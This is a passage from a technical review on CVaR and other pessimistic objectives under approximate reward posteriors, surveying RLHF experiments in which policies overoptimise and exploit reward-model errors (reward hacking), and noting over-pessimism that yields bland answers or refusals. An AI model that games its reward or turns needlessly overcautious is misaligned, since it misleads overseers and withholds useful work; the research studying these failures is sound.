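An approximation can have exactly the right mean and variance but the wrong tail. The table compares the CVaR of a normal distribution with that of a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

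| Tail level | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.75 | −1.68 |
| 5% | −2.06 | −2.24 |
| 1% | −2.67 | −4.04 |

An agent that fits a normal distribution to this Student-t posterior gets the mean right, is slightly too cautious at 10%, and underestimates the shortfall at 1% by a third. A developer who checked the approximation only at 10% would not detect the much larger error at 1%.

Using too few posterior samples also makes tail estimates unreliable. Five independent samples have only a 23% chance of including a hypothesis with 5% posterior probability, and a 95% chance requires 59 samples. Even for a smooth normal posterior, estimating the 5% CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 6 times as many samples, and the 1% CVaR takes about 21 times as many. Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives*,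 put the factor at 100 or more for a 1% CVaR when the goal is a fixed relative error.

Common measures of fit change little when an approximation omits a tail. Suppose an approximation leaves out a hypothesis with a probability of 5% and rescales the rest. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. A normal approximation to a normal posterior has about the same divergence if it has the right width but its centre is off by a third of a standard deviation. That error shifts both the mean and CVaR by a third of a standard deviation, whereas leaving out the hypothesis can change the 5% CVaR by any amount, depending on how low its reward is.

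In the five-rater example, the Laplace approximation's error in the 5% CVaR was about 1.6 times its error in the mean for the response that won every vote, and 2.5 times for the one that lost. Tail-focused objectives therefore amplify errors that come from too few samples or the wrong shape, but not errors that all ensemble members share, which shift the mean and CVaR equally.

### How far a tail objective magnifies an error

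The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If an approximate posterior is at distance W from the exact one, its mean is off by at most W. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove that its CVaR is off by at most W/α, where α is the tail level. The proof uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the highest value of s − (1/α) · E[max(0, s − R)] over all thresholds s:

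1. For a fixed s, the shortfall max(0, s − R) never changes by more than R does. Moving probability an average distance W therefore changes the expected shortfall by at most W.
2. The whole expression then changes by at most W/α, whatever s is.
3. If two functions of s never differ by more than W/α, their highest values don't either.

Some errors reach this limit. If an approximation lowers every reward in the worst fraction α by W/α, it moves probability an average distance of exactly W and lowers CVaR by W/α. The CVaR error is then 20 times W at a tail level of 5% and 100 times W at 1%.

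Misplaced probability has a similar effect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the exact posterior gives a response a reward of 0 with probability 2% and 1 otherwise. The mean is 0.98. The worst 5% is the 2% at 0 and another 3% at 1, so the 5% CVaR is 0.6. An approximation that misses the zero-reward hypothesis gives 1 for both, so its error is 0.02 in the mean and 0.4 in the CVaR. These are the largest errors that misplacing 2% of the probability can cause in the two numbers. At a tail level of 1%, the exact CVaR is 0 and the approximate one is 1, which is the largest error possible on this scale.

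The factor 1/α holds for every pair of distributions, so it is looser than necessary for most of them. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) gets tighter bounds by finding the worst distribution within a given distance of the observed samples. For rewards, that distribution moves the misplaced probability from the best outcomes to the lowest possible reward. If the worst 5% of samples all score 0.2 and the lowest possible reward is 0, misplacing 2% can lower CVaR only from 0.2 to 0.12.

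It is harder to establish with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of the probability is misplaced. That takes about 4,600 independent samples, by a standard inequality that Liang and Luo use. At the same confidence, five samples guarantee only that no more than 61% is misplaced.

Many errors change CVaR by far less than the bound. If an approximation adds 0.5 to every plausible reward of a response, the mean and CVaR both rise by 0.5, while the bound at a tail level of 5% is 10. Errors in the standard deviation of a normal posterior also have effects far below the bound. An error of 0.1 changes the 5% CVaR by 0.21 and the 1% CVaR by 0.27.

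If an approximate posterior misstates the spread by the same factor for every response, retuning k in the rule μ − kσ can correct the error. CVaR is harder to retune because the developer can only change the tail level. For normal posteriors with half the correct spread, the developer would have to lower the tail level from 5% to about 0.005%, which is far too small for a small ensemble to estimate.

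An uneven error is worse. In this invented example, the approximation has the right spread for a familiar response but half the right spread for an unfamiliar one:

| | Familiar response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| True standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True CVaR at 5% | −0.03 | −0.66 |
| Estimated CVaR at 5% | −0.03 | 0.37 |
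| Estimate with the penalty doubled | −1.06 | −0.66 |

The familiar response has the better CVaR, but the agent chooses the unfamiliar one. Changing k doesn't alter that choice, because the two estimated spreads are equal. An agent that maximised the mean would choose the same response, so being cautious neither helps nor does extra harm here.

More data can also reduce the effect of approximation errors. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) proves that when agents apply CVaR to a posterior over how their environment behaves, the resulting pessimism grows with risk aversion but shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. If an approximation gets the posterior's spread wrong by a fixed percentage, the effect on CVaR shrinks at the same rate. But the theorem assumes that the number of observations of the actions the policy takes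 grows in proportion to N. Comparisons of ordinary responses do not narrow the reward posterior in this way for a new kind of response.

### Searching for overstated lower bounds

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value tends to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their example has three options whose true values are equally spaced, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give revised figures for the average disappointment, which is the estimate for the chosen option minus its true value:

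| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The chosen option falls furthest short of its estimated value when the options are equally good, but then the choice makes no difference. A badly overstated value is therefore poor evidence of a bad decision.

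The curse applies to a lower bound as well as to a mean. Suppose there are 100 responses, each with a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an agent has five independent posterior samples for each. If it picks the response with the highest sample average, that average is about 1.1, so it overstates the posterior mean by 1.1. If it picks the response whose lowest sample is highest, that sample is about 0.4. The response's true 5% CVaR is −2.06, so the sample overstates it by about 2.4. A little over a third of this error would occur without any selection, because the lowest of five samples is on average only 1.2 below the mean, while the CVaR is 2.06 below it.

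So the third premise holds, and more strongly for the tail than for the mean. The numbers would be smaller for a real ensemble because similar responses get similar errors, so 100 candidates give fewer than 100 independent chances of a favorable error.

A developer can correct the reported value by choosing a response with some of the samples and estimating its value with the rest. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several such corrections for choosing among treatments. Cross-fitting, which splits the data and swaps the roles of the parts, did best when the treatments were similar, while resampling often had low error when they differed moderately. Splitting removes the inflation that comes from chance, but it doesn't remove an error that both groups of samples share.

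### A worse estimate can give a better choice

Two invented examples show why sensitivity to error and decision quality must be assessed separately. In both, the agent has five independent posterior samples for each response. With the exact posterior, it would choose correctly using either the mean or the 5% CVaR.

In the first example, the 100 responses above compete with a familiar response that has a known reward of 0.5. The familiar response is the right choice, because the others have a mean of 0. But at least one of the 100 almost always has a sample average above 0.5.

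In the second example, response H has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Response T has a reward of 1 with probability 95% and −9 with probability 5%, so its mean is 0.5 and its 5% CVaR is −9. H is the right choice, but 77% of the time none of the five samples includes T's bad outcome.

| | Wrong choices using the average of five samples | Wrong choices using the lowest of five samples |
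|---|---|---|
| 100 uncertain responses against a known one | Almost 100% | 24% |
| H against T | 39% | 75% |

In the first example, the tail estimate is much further from the truth than the average is, but it leads to a far better choice. The samples for the uncertain responses disagree, and taking the lowest sample penalises that disagreement. In the second example, the samples usually agree about the dangerous response and disagree about the safe one, so taking the lowest sample nearly doubles the rate of wrong choices. Caution therefore helps when the approximation shows more spread for the responses that are actually riskier, even if its tail estimates are inaccurate.

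*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the danger was absent from the data. A simulated car could take a short route through three hazardous cells or a longer safe route. The short route had the higher expected reward, but the car would crash on about 27% of drives along it. The agents planned from a fixed dataset with many observations of the safe cells but only k of each hazardous one.

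An agent that minimised the CVaR of its losses took the short route as long as the data contained no crash, because it estimated the probability of a crash as zero. It switched to the safe route when it had more observations. An agent that maximised expected reward took the short route however many observations it had. Minimising CVaR therefore failed when the estimate was bad, but it was never less safe than maximising expected reward.

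A third agent never crashed. For each cell it kept a credal set, containing every crash probability that explained the data nearly as well as the best estimate, and it planned for the worst of them. For example, if the set includes every probability under which the data are at least 5% as likely as under the best estimate, it runs from 0 to 26% after ten safe passes through a cell. This agent had the same tail objective but succeeded because it represented its ignorance better. However, the task favoured caution, since the safe route's only disadvantage was that it took longer.

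### Portfolios chosen from limited data

Finance offers a more direct test, because researchers can simulate a market and know the true risk of every portfolio. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) simulated 50, 200 or 400 months of returns on five stock indices. From these returns, they chose one portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR of losses at a 1% tail level and another with the lowest estimated variance. One percent of 50 months is only half a month, so with 50 months of data the estimated CVaR was just the loss in the worst month.

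The table gives ranges over 50 simulated histories. In the market with shocks, all the indices fell together in 5% of months, and the sizes of the falls were heavy-tailed.

| Market and data | True CVaR loss of the minimum-variance portfolio | True CVaR loss of the minimum-CVaR portfolio | CVaR loss the second investor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 50 months | 4.7–5.6% | 4.7–7.2% | 1.7–3.8% |
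| Normal, 400 months | 4.6–4.7% | 4.6–5.6% | 3.8–5.0% |
| Heavy-tailed shocks, 50 months | 9.9–21.5% | 10.4–27.6% | 2.6–6.9% |
| Heavy-tailed shocks, 400 months | 9.8–15.8% | 9.9–11.8% | 5.6–9.5% |

With 50 months of data, the investor who minimised CVaR always underestimated the risk in both markets. Lim and colleagues also estimated CVaR for randomly drawn portfolios and found only a slight underestimate, so most of the investor's error came from choosing the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR. In a third market, with exponentially distributed shocks, minimum-CVaR portfolios based on 50 months of data had true losses of 22% to 111%, compared with 23% to 24% for minimum-variance portfolios. (Losses could exceed 100% because the portfolios could include short positions.) The journal version is *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization: Coherent but fragile* (2011).

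CVaR was the better objective, however, when shocks were heavy-tailed and data were sufficient. With 400 months of data, the worst minimum-CVaR portfolio had a true loss of 11.8%, compared with 15.8% for the worst minimum-variance portfolio. But Lim and colleagues say that investors rarely use more than five years of data, because markets change. In their 2023 tutorial, Deo and Murthy cite a calculation that, with 100 stocks and a tail level of 2.5%, getting within 10% of the optimal CVaR takes about 14 years of observations.

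The comparison is also between two cautious rules, and estimating the mean turned out to be the bigger problem. When investors in the normal market had 50 months of data and aimed for an expected return of 0.4% a month, the true CVaR loss depended mainly on whether they knew the expected returns:

| | Minimising variance | Minimising CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Expected returns known | 6.1–6.9% | 6.2–9.4% |
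| Expected returns estimated | 4.7–22.1% | 4.9–21.5% |

Knowing the expected returns mattered much more than the choice of risk measure. For a small ensemble, these results favour a spread penalty over CVaR, as Hahami and colleagues recommend. The results don't support dropping the penalty and trusting the estimated mean.

### Thompson sampling with a flawed posterior

Approximation errors can also worsen decisions that involve no tail objective. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, takes the best action under that hypothesis, and updates the posterior on the observed reward. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) tested it with two actions whose average rewards were 0.6 and 0.5, and a prior that wrongly favoured the worse one. The test compared the exact posterior with one 4.5 times as wide and one 0.3 times as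 wide. Over 100 steps, sampling from either distorted posterior lost more reward than sampling from the exact one. The sampler kept returning to the worse action under the wide posterior and mostly settled on it under the narrow one.

Phan and colleagues also prove that, for suitable priors, an agent can lose reward at a constant rate forever even if the divergence between its approximation and the exact posterior stays below a small constant. This can happen when the approximation leads the agent never to select the best action, so it gets no data that would correct the mistake. These are worst-case constructions, and they note that low losses remain possible.

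Forced exploration is a partial remedy. The agent sometimes picks an action at random, with a probability that falls towards zero slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action. With this exploration, the average loss per step goes to zero if the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior stays bounded, even by a large constant. Bounding the divergence in the opposite direction does not give this guarantee, because the approximation can continue to assign some probability to the worse action.

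A pessimistic agent that collects its own data can have the same problem. If its posterior for the best action is too wide, it avoids that action and never gets the observations that would narrow the posterior. Chatbot developers could get around this by asking people to rate a few random responses. Random exploration is less acceptable where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

### Fitting the approximation to the decision

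If a general-purpose approximation neglects the tail, developers could build one for the decision it will support. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) propose this in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*. They illustrate it with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is unknown. The operator can shut the plant down at a moderate cost or keep it running and risk a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical temperature.

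This invented example shows how standard methods go wrong. Suppose a plant's temperature is about 300 degrees with probability 95% (standard deviation 10) and about 400 degrees with probability 5% (standard deviation 5). A temperature above 390 causes a meltdown, with a loss of 1,000, while shutting the plant down causes a loss of 10. So the operator should shut it down if the probability of a meltdown is above 1%.

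| | Probability of a meltdown | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 4.9% | Shut down |
| Normal distribution fitted to the large peak | Practically 0 | Keep running |
| Normal distribution with the exact mean and variance | 0.02% | Keep running |

Minimising KL(q ‖ p), where q is the approximation and p the posterior, tends to give the approximation in the second row, while minimising KL(p ‖ q) gives the one in the third. A loss-calibrated approximation is any normal distribution that leads to a shutdown, even if it otherwise describes the temperature badly.

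Finding one without knowing the right decision in advance is difficult. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues suggest an alternating procedure:

1. Turn each loss L into a positive utility M − L, where M is a constant larger than any loss.
2. For the current action, multiply the posterior by the utility, rescale it, and fit q to the result.
3. Choose the action with the highest average log utility under q, and return to step 2.

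As M grows, this becomes ordinary variational inference. In classification tests, the procedure did better than a method that ignored the losses, and its advantage was greater when some mistakes carried larger losses than others.

The procedure can also get stuck on its starting decision. In the power-plant example with M = 1,001, if it starts from the decision to keep running, high temperatures have a utility of 1 and safe ones a utility of 1,001. Step 2 therefore gives high temperatures almost no weight, and step 3 chooses to keep running again. This is a bad error for a cautious agent because it gives little weight to the hypotheses that count against the current plan.

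Later work makes the idea easier to combine with existing methods. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) builds it into expectation propagation, another standard way to fit an approximate posterior. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) shows how to correct a network's predictions after inference, whichever method produced them, which would suit a developer who already has an ensemble.

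CVaR fits this framework fairly well because it is an expected utility once the threshold s is fixed, and an algorithm could update s along with the action. But a language model can give a vast number of responses, and the calibration would have to be updated as the policy changes. Loss calibration also aims for the decision that the exact posterior would support, so it does not correct model error.

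### Extrapolating the tail

Another option is to estimate the far tail from the less extreme outcomes, which are more plentiful. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, start from a theorem about losses beyond a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the amount by which losses exceed u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means a heavier tail. If losses are rewards with the sign reversed and ξ is not zero, the estimated CVaR of the loss is

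u + σ/(1 − ξ) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), with s = P(loss > u)/α.

Suppose 10 of 100 posterior samples have rewards below −1.5, so u = 1.5, and a fit gives σ = 0.5. For a tail level of 1%, s is 10. The estimated CVaR of the reward is −3.5 if ξ is 0.1, −4.6 if it is 0.3 and −6.8 if it is 0.5. Ten values are too few to distinguish between these shapes, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.4.

A threshold closer to the centre of the distribution would provide more data, but the Pareto formula fits less well there. Troop and colleagues derive a correction for the resulting bias. In their simulations, the correction allowed a much lower threshold and gave better estimates than competing methods.

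Deo and Murthy (2020) extrapolate the gradient of CVaR, which gives the direction in which to improve a policy, from a tail level α₀ to a smaller level α. If losses have heavy tails that look alike at different scales, the gradient at α is approximately (α₀/α)^ξ times the gradient at α₀. With ξ = 0.3, going from 10% to 1% doubles the gradient. If ξ is the same for every policy, this changes the gradient's length but not its direction. An agent that optimises only CVaR would then end up with the same policy at both levels, and the extrapolation would matter only when the agent weighs CVaR against the mean.

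Both methods assume heavy tails, which a posterior over rewards may not have. In the five-rater example, the normal prior makes both tails of the posterior fall off as fast as a normal distribution's, so a positive ξ would exaggerate the risk. Extrapolation also assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the nearer one. If 5% of the posterior sits in a separate peak that no sample has reached, the samples contain no information about how low that peak is.

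Importance sampling, as Deo and Murthy explain in their tutorial, draws from a distribution in which bad outcomes are common and weights each draw by the ratio of its true probability to its sampling probability. For a linear reward head, developers can compute the posterior up to a constant, so they could look for heads that fit the feedback but score a given response very low. They would have to repeat the search for other responses, and they could find only reasons for a low score that the frozen features can represent.

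## Evidence from language models trained or selected with pessimistic rewards

An ensemble can beat a single reward model just by averaging its members' scores. To measure what pessimism adds, researchers therefore need to compare a pessimistic rule with the mean of the same ensemble. They also need to optimise strongly, because weak optimisation exploits few of the reward model's errors, and to evaluate the results with a judge that doesn't share those errors. Few experiments on language models meet all these conditions.

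### Averaging and caution in the first experiments

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran the first tests of ensembles against overoptimisation in RLHF for language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold reward model, which also supplied the training labels, had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same data with different seeds. They compared optimising the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. For best-of-n sampling, they went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm, which improves the policy through many small updates.

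With 44-million-parameter reward models and accurate labels, best-of-n under each of the three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) reached a final gold score about 30% higher than with the average single reward model. With 25% of the labels wrong, the advantage was about 75%. In that noisy setting, the mean overoptimised, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

They also counted how often each ensemble's final response got a higher gold score than a single reward model's. The table gives these win rates for noisy labels and λ = 0.5.

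| Optimisation and reward model size | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty | Added by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 3.6 points |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 0.4 points |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 1.5 points |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% | 8.2 points |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% | 6.9 points |

Averaging accounted for most of the benefit in best-of-n, but in PPO the mean of the smallest reward models hardly beat a single model, and nearly all of the gain came from the penalty. The minimum, which has nothing to tune, won 58.3% of comparisons in best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models and 57.9% in PPO with the smallest ones.

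These win rates look modest beside a 75% gain in average score. This may be because a single reward model occasionally selects a very bad response, which lowers its average score a lot but counts as only one lost comparison.

Caution probably helps more in PPO than in best-of-n because PPO can move the policy towards responses that one ensemble member overrates, whereas best-of-n can only choose among responses that the original policy already writes. The measured disagreement is consistent with this. With noisy labels, the variance among the members rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved to responses on which the members disagreed, so disagreement could reveal at least some of the errors it exploited. The low variance under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the penalty trained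 the policy to keep disagreement low, and the policy could still have exploited an error that all members share.

Checking loss on held-out comparisons would not have identified the unreliable reward models. The single reward model with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did.

### Penalties without averaging

A Laplace approximation leaves the reward model's mean score unchanged, so researchers can use it to test the effect of caution alone. Yang and colleagues ran this test in 2024 with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the selected ones with the same kind of 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues used.

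Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace standard deviation or variance gave clearly better results at large n. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance was perhaps slightly better at smaller n. The penalty also grew with n, so the approximate posterior was wider for responses selected at larger n, as a cautious agent needs.

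A plain ensemble also did much better than the single model, and penalising the ensemble improved it further. The penalty ignored disagreement between members, so this further improvement is evidence for the Laplace estimate, not for disagreement as a warning sign. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that the method also gave the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but all the experiments in their main text use best-of-n.

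Zhang and colleagues used last-layer uncertainty, which also needs only one reward model. They first checked whether it tracked errors during PPO by comparing, every ten steps, the uncertainty of the policy's responses with the gap between the learned reward and the score from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The uncertainty rose with the gap on both dialogue and summaries. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three smaller reward models, with about the same total size, did not rise steadily on summaries, and increasing the ensemble to five members did not help.

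They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies. GPT-4 judged the responses, and humans also labelled them because GPT-4's verdicts depended on the order of the two responses. The policy trained with a penalty on each response's uncertainty won 50% of comparisons with plain PPO on summaries and lost 30%. On dialogue it won 33.5% and lost 27%. The reported percentages are consistent with 100 summaries and 200 dialogues. If those were the sample sizes, the lead is about 2.3 standard errors on summaries but only 1.2 on dialogue.

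On summaries, AdvPO, the policy-level method, beat plain PPO by 75% to 18% and a version of PPO that used the same reference responses as AdvPO by 55% to 39%. On dialogue, it beat that version by 35.5% to 25%. The two comparisons with that version are fairer measures of what pessimism added. With the same assumed sample sizes, AdvPO's lead in each is a little under two standard errors.

### Cheaper and more varied ensembles

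In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three linear heads to one shared network to save memory during PPO. They fine-tuned the network along with the heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and the reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 passes of PPO, the gold score under a single reward model rose and then fell. The three heads reduced this fall about as much as three separate reward models did.

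The main experiments did not include a policy trained on the mean of the heads, so their results do not distinguish the effect of caution from that of averaging. Ahmed and colleagues chose the minimum partly because of Coste and colleagues' results. Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three and four ensemble members, with little further improvement at five, but Ahmed and colleagues cite the results as showing no gain beyond three.

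Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, compared a penalty with the mean directly. They trained five LoRA adapters and added a term to the loss that makes the adapters differ:

1. Stack the adapters' A matrices into one large matrix. If all the adapters were identical, its rank would be no higher than that of one adapter.
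2. Measure the stack's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which serves as a computable substitute for rank.
3. Divide by the overall size of the matrix, so that the adapters can't score well just by having large weights, and reward a high result during training.

With ordinary adapters, the uncertainty rose steeply early in PPO and then no longer distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. With diversified adapters, it rose more gradually throughout training, but the policy trained on the ensemble mean still overoptimised badly. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from that mean, the gold score no longer declined across four training seeds. In this case, diversifying the members did not remove the need for a penalty.

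Results from another group, Zhang and colleagues, cast some doubt on this method. They tried penalised LoRA ensembles with and without the diversity term and kept the better version for each dataset. Their own method, AdvPO, beat that version by 84% to 16% on summaries and 65.5% to 19% on dialogue. AdvPO beat plain PPO by only 31% to 20% on dialogue, so the penalised ensemble was probably worse there than no penalty. This inference is indirect, and win rates need not be consistent across pairs of policies. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

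### Uncertainty as a brake on drift

Instead of lowering uncertain rewards, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, made it more expensive for the policy to change where the reward was uncertain. Their adjusted reward is

r(x, y) − β · σ(x, y) · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where σ is the standard deviation across ten heads on a frozen network. An uncertain response loses nothing if the policy writes it about as often as before. If the policy writes it much more often, the cost is proportional to σ.

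They trained 40 GPT-2 policies with this rule and 40 with ordinary PPO, using one head's score at a time as the reward. The policies had to continue the opening words of film reviews by up to ten tokens. They adjusted β so that both groups ended equally far from the original policy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the results.

| Policies | Average score | Variance between policies |
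|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty-weighted PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The cautious policies scored more consistently, but their average gain was only a fifth of the ordinary policies' gain. Banerjee and Gopalan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a related cautious rule is less likely to produce a policy worse than the original. The experiment does not clearly support this. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies and 27% of the ordinary ones would fall below the original average of 0.19. The cautious policies would still do better in the worst cases, with a 5% CVaR of about −0.01 against −0.17. Whether that justifies the smaller average gain depends on how bad a very low-scoring policy would be.

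The theorem assumes that reward errors are normally distributed and independent across responses. Errors that affect a whole style of response, such as a preference for length, violate the independence assumption.

### Predicted spread and quantiles

Several newer methods train one reward model to output a distribution over rewards for each response. Penalizing the spread of this distribution does not necessarily penalize epistemic uncertainty.

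In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter reward model two outputs, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over a response's reward. The training loss averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the reward distributions of the two responses being compared. They measured a response's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses, and subtracted λ times this overlap from the mean.

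The overlap responded to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It rose as more training labels were reversed, peaked when about half were reversed, and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. It was also 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on familiar chat. So the signal has an epistemic component, but it comes from a single network's extrapolation, and the penalty does not distinguish label noise from unfamiliarity.

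Overlap is also a questionable measure of uncertainty for a policy under optimisation. For two responses with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are 4 points apart. A response with an unusually high predicted reward therefore gets a small penalty, although it is the kind of response most likely to be overrated. A large spread can also reduce the overlap, which falls from 1 to 0.44 when the means are equal but one standard deviation is ten times the other. Because the method compares responses to different prompts, the overlap also depends partly on the constants that comparisons within a prompt cannot determine.

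Even so, the overlap penalty worked better than the alternatives in Sun and colleagues' PPO experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy. With an ordinary reward model, the judge's score started to decline after about 1,500 steps, and a five-model ensemble delayed the decline only slightly. With the overlap penalty, the score peaked higher and started to decline after about 3,000 steps. The two-output model without a penalty was only slightly better than the ordinary one, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

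The conformal method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of group-based training. Under GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 then have the same effect on the policy as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, even if differences of 0.01 are just noise.

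Pan and colleagues estimate quantiles of the reward and calibrate them by conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals on held-out data until they contain the true value as often as they should. They then use the resulting uncertainty to reweight each response's influence on training. They report better calibration, less reward hacking and better responses than standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

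Quantiles of a predicted reward do not measure epistemic uncertainty, even after calibration. The usual conformal guarantee holds only on average and only for new data that resemble the calibration data. PPO and GRPO are meant to change the model's responses, so intervals with correct coverage before training may be too narrow afterwards. Reweighting differs from pessimism because training still makes an overrated response more likely when it gets half the normal weight, only more slowly.

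Some methods apply CVaR to a distribution other than the one over plausible reward functions. For example, *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) takes the reward function as given and uses CVaR to improve the worst images from a generator. Among these language-model experiments, Coste and colleagues' minimum over ensemble members is the closest to CVaR over plausible rewards. With five members, the minimum equals CVaR at any tail level up to 20%.

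### Gains over the mean and over a single model

In the table, a method with only one reward model has no separate ensemble mean, so the comparison is with its own unpenalised score.

| Experiment | Risk rule | Gain over the unpenalised mean | Gain over a single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n | Variance penalty, five members | 0.4 to 3.6 points of win rate | Wins 58% to 74% |
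| Coste and colleagues, PPO | Variance penalty, five members | 7 to 8 points of win rate | Wins 59% to 63% |
| Yang and colleagues, best-of-n | Laplace spread penalty | Higher gold score at large n | Higher gold score at large n |
| Zhai and colleagues, PPO | Standard deviation penalty, five adapters | Removes the decline in gold score | Higher gold score |
| Ahmed and colleagues, PPO | Minimum of three heads | Not compared | Less overoptimisation |
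| Zhang and colleagues, PPO | Last-layer penalty per response | Wins 50% to 30% on summaries, 33.5% to 27% on dialogue | Same comparison |
| Banerjee and Gopalan, PPO | Drift weighted by uncertainty | Not compared | Average score lower by 0.12 |
| Sun and colleagues, PPO | Overlap penalty | Later decline, higher peak | Decline at about 3,000 steps instead of 1,500 |
| Pan and colleagues, GRPO | Influence reweighted by uncertainty | Not compared with an ensemble mean | Less reward hacking |

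Caution helps most clearly in reinforcement learning that continues well past the point where an unpenalised reward fails. This partly explains why Eisenstein and colleagues usually found the mean at least as good as cautious rules in best-of-64, which allows only about 3.2 nats of divergence, and why Afrin and Shihab's audit found no reliably best rule for choosing among 32 answers. But caution added little to Coste and colleagues' win rates even at 8.4 nats, so PPO's ability to produce new kinds of response probably matters as well.

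### Over-pessimism

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of an unfamiliar answer whether the answer is good or bad. Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new kind of answer has an estimate of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Under the rule μ − kσ, any k above 1.25 selects the familiar answer. But if these estimates are right and the errors are normal and independent, the new answer has an 84% chance of being better.

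The overlap penalty worked well with λ = 10, but λ = 100 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. Sun and colleagues measured average overlaps between 0.03 and 0.065 on test datasets, so a λ of 10 subtracts about 0.3 to 0.65 points and a λ of 100 subtracts about 3 to 6.5. The larger penalty is comparable to the entire improvement in the judge's score during training.

Milder over-pessimism is harder to notice because the policy stays close to the original. If the original policy gives short or bland answers, an overly cautious policy will continue to do so, and its reward will look stable. Zhai and colleagues warn that their penalty may be too conservative about high-quality responses that are only slightly unfamiliar. Developers could check for over-pessimism by tracking response length, refusals and distance from the original policy as they raise the penalty.

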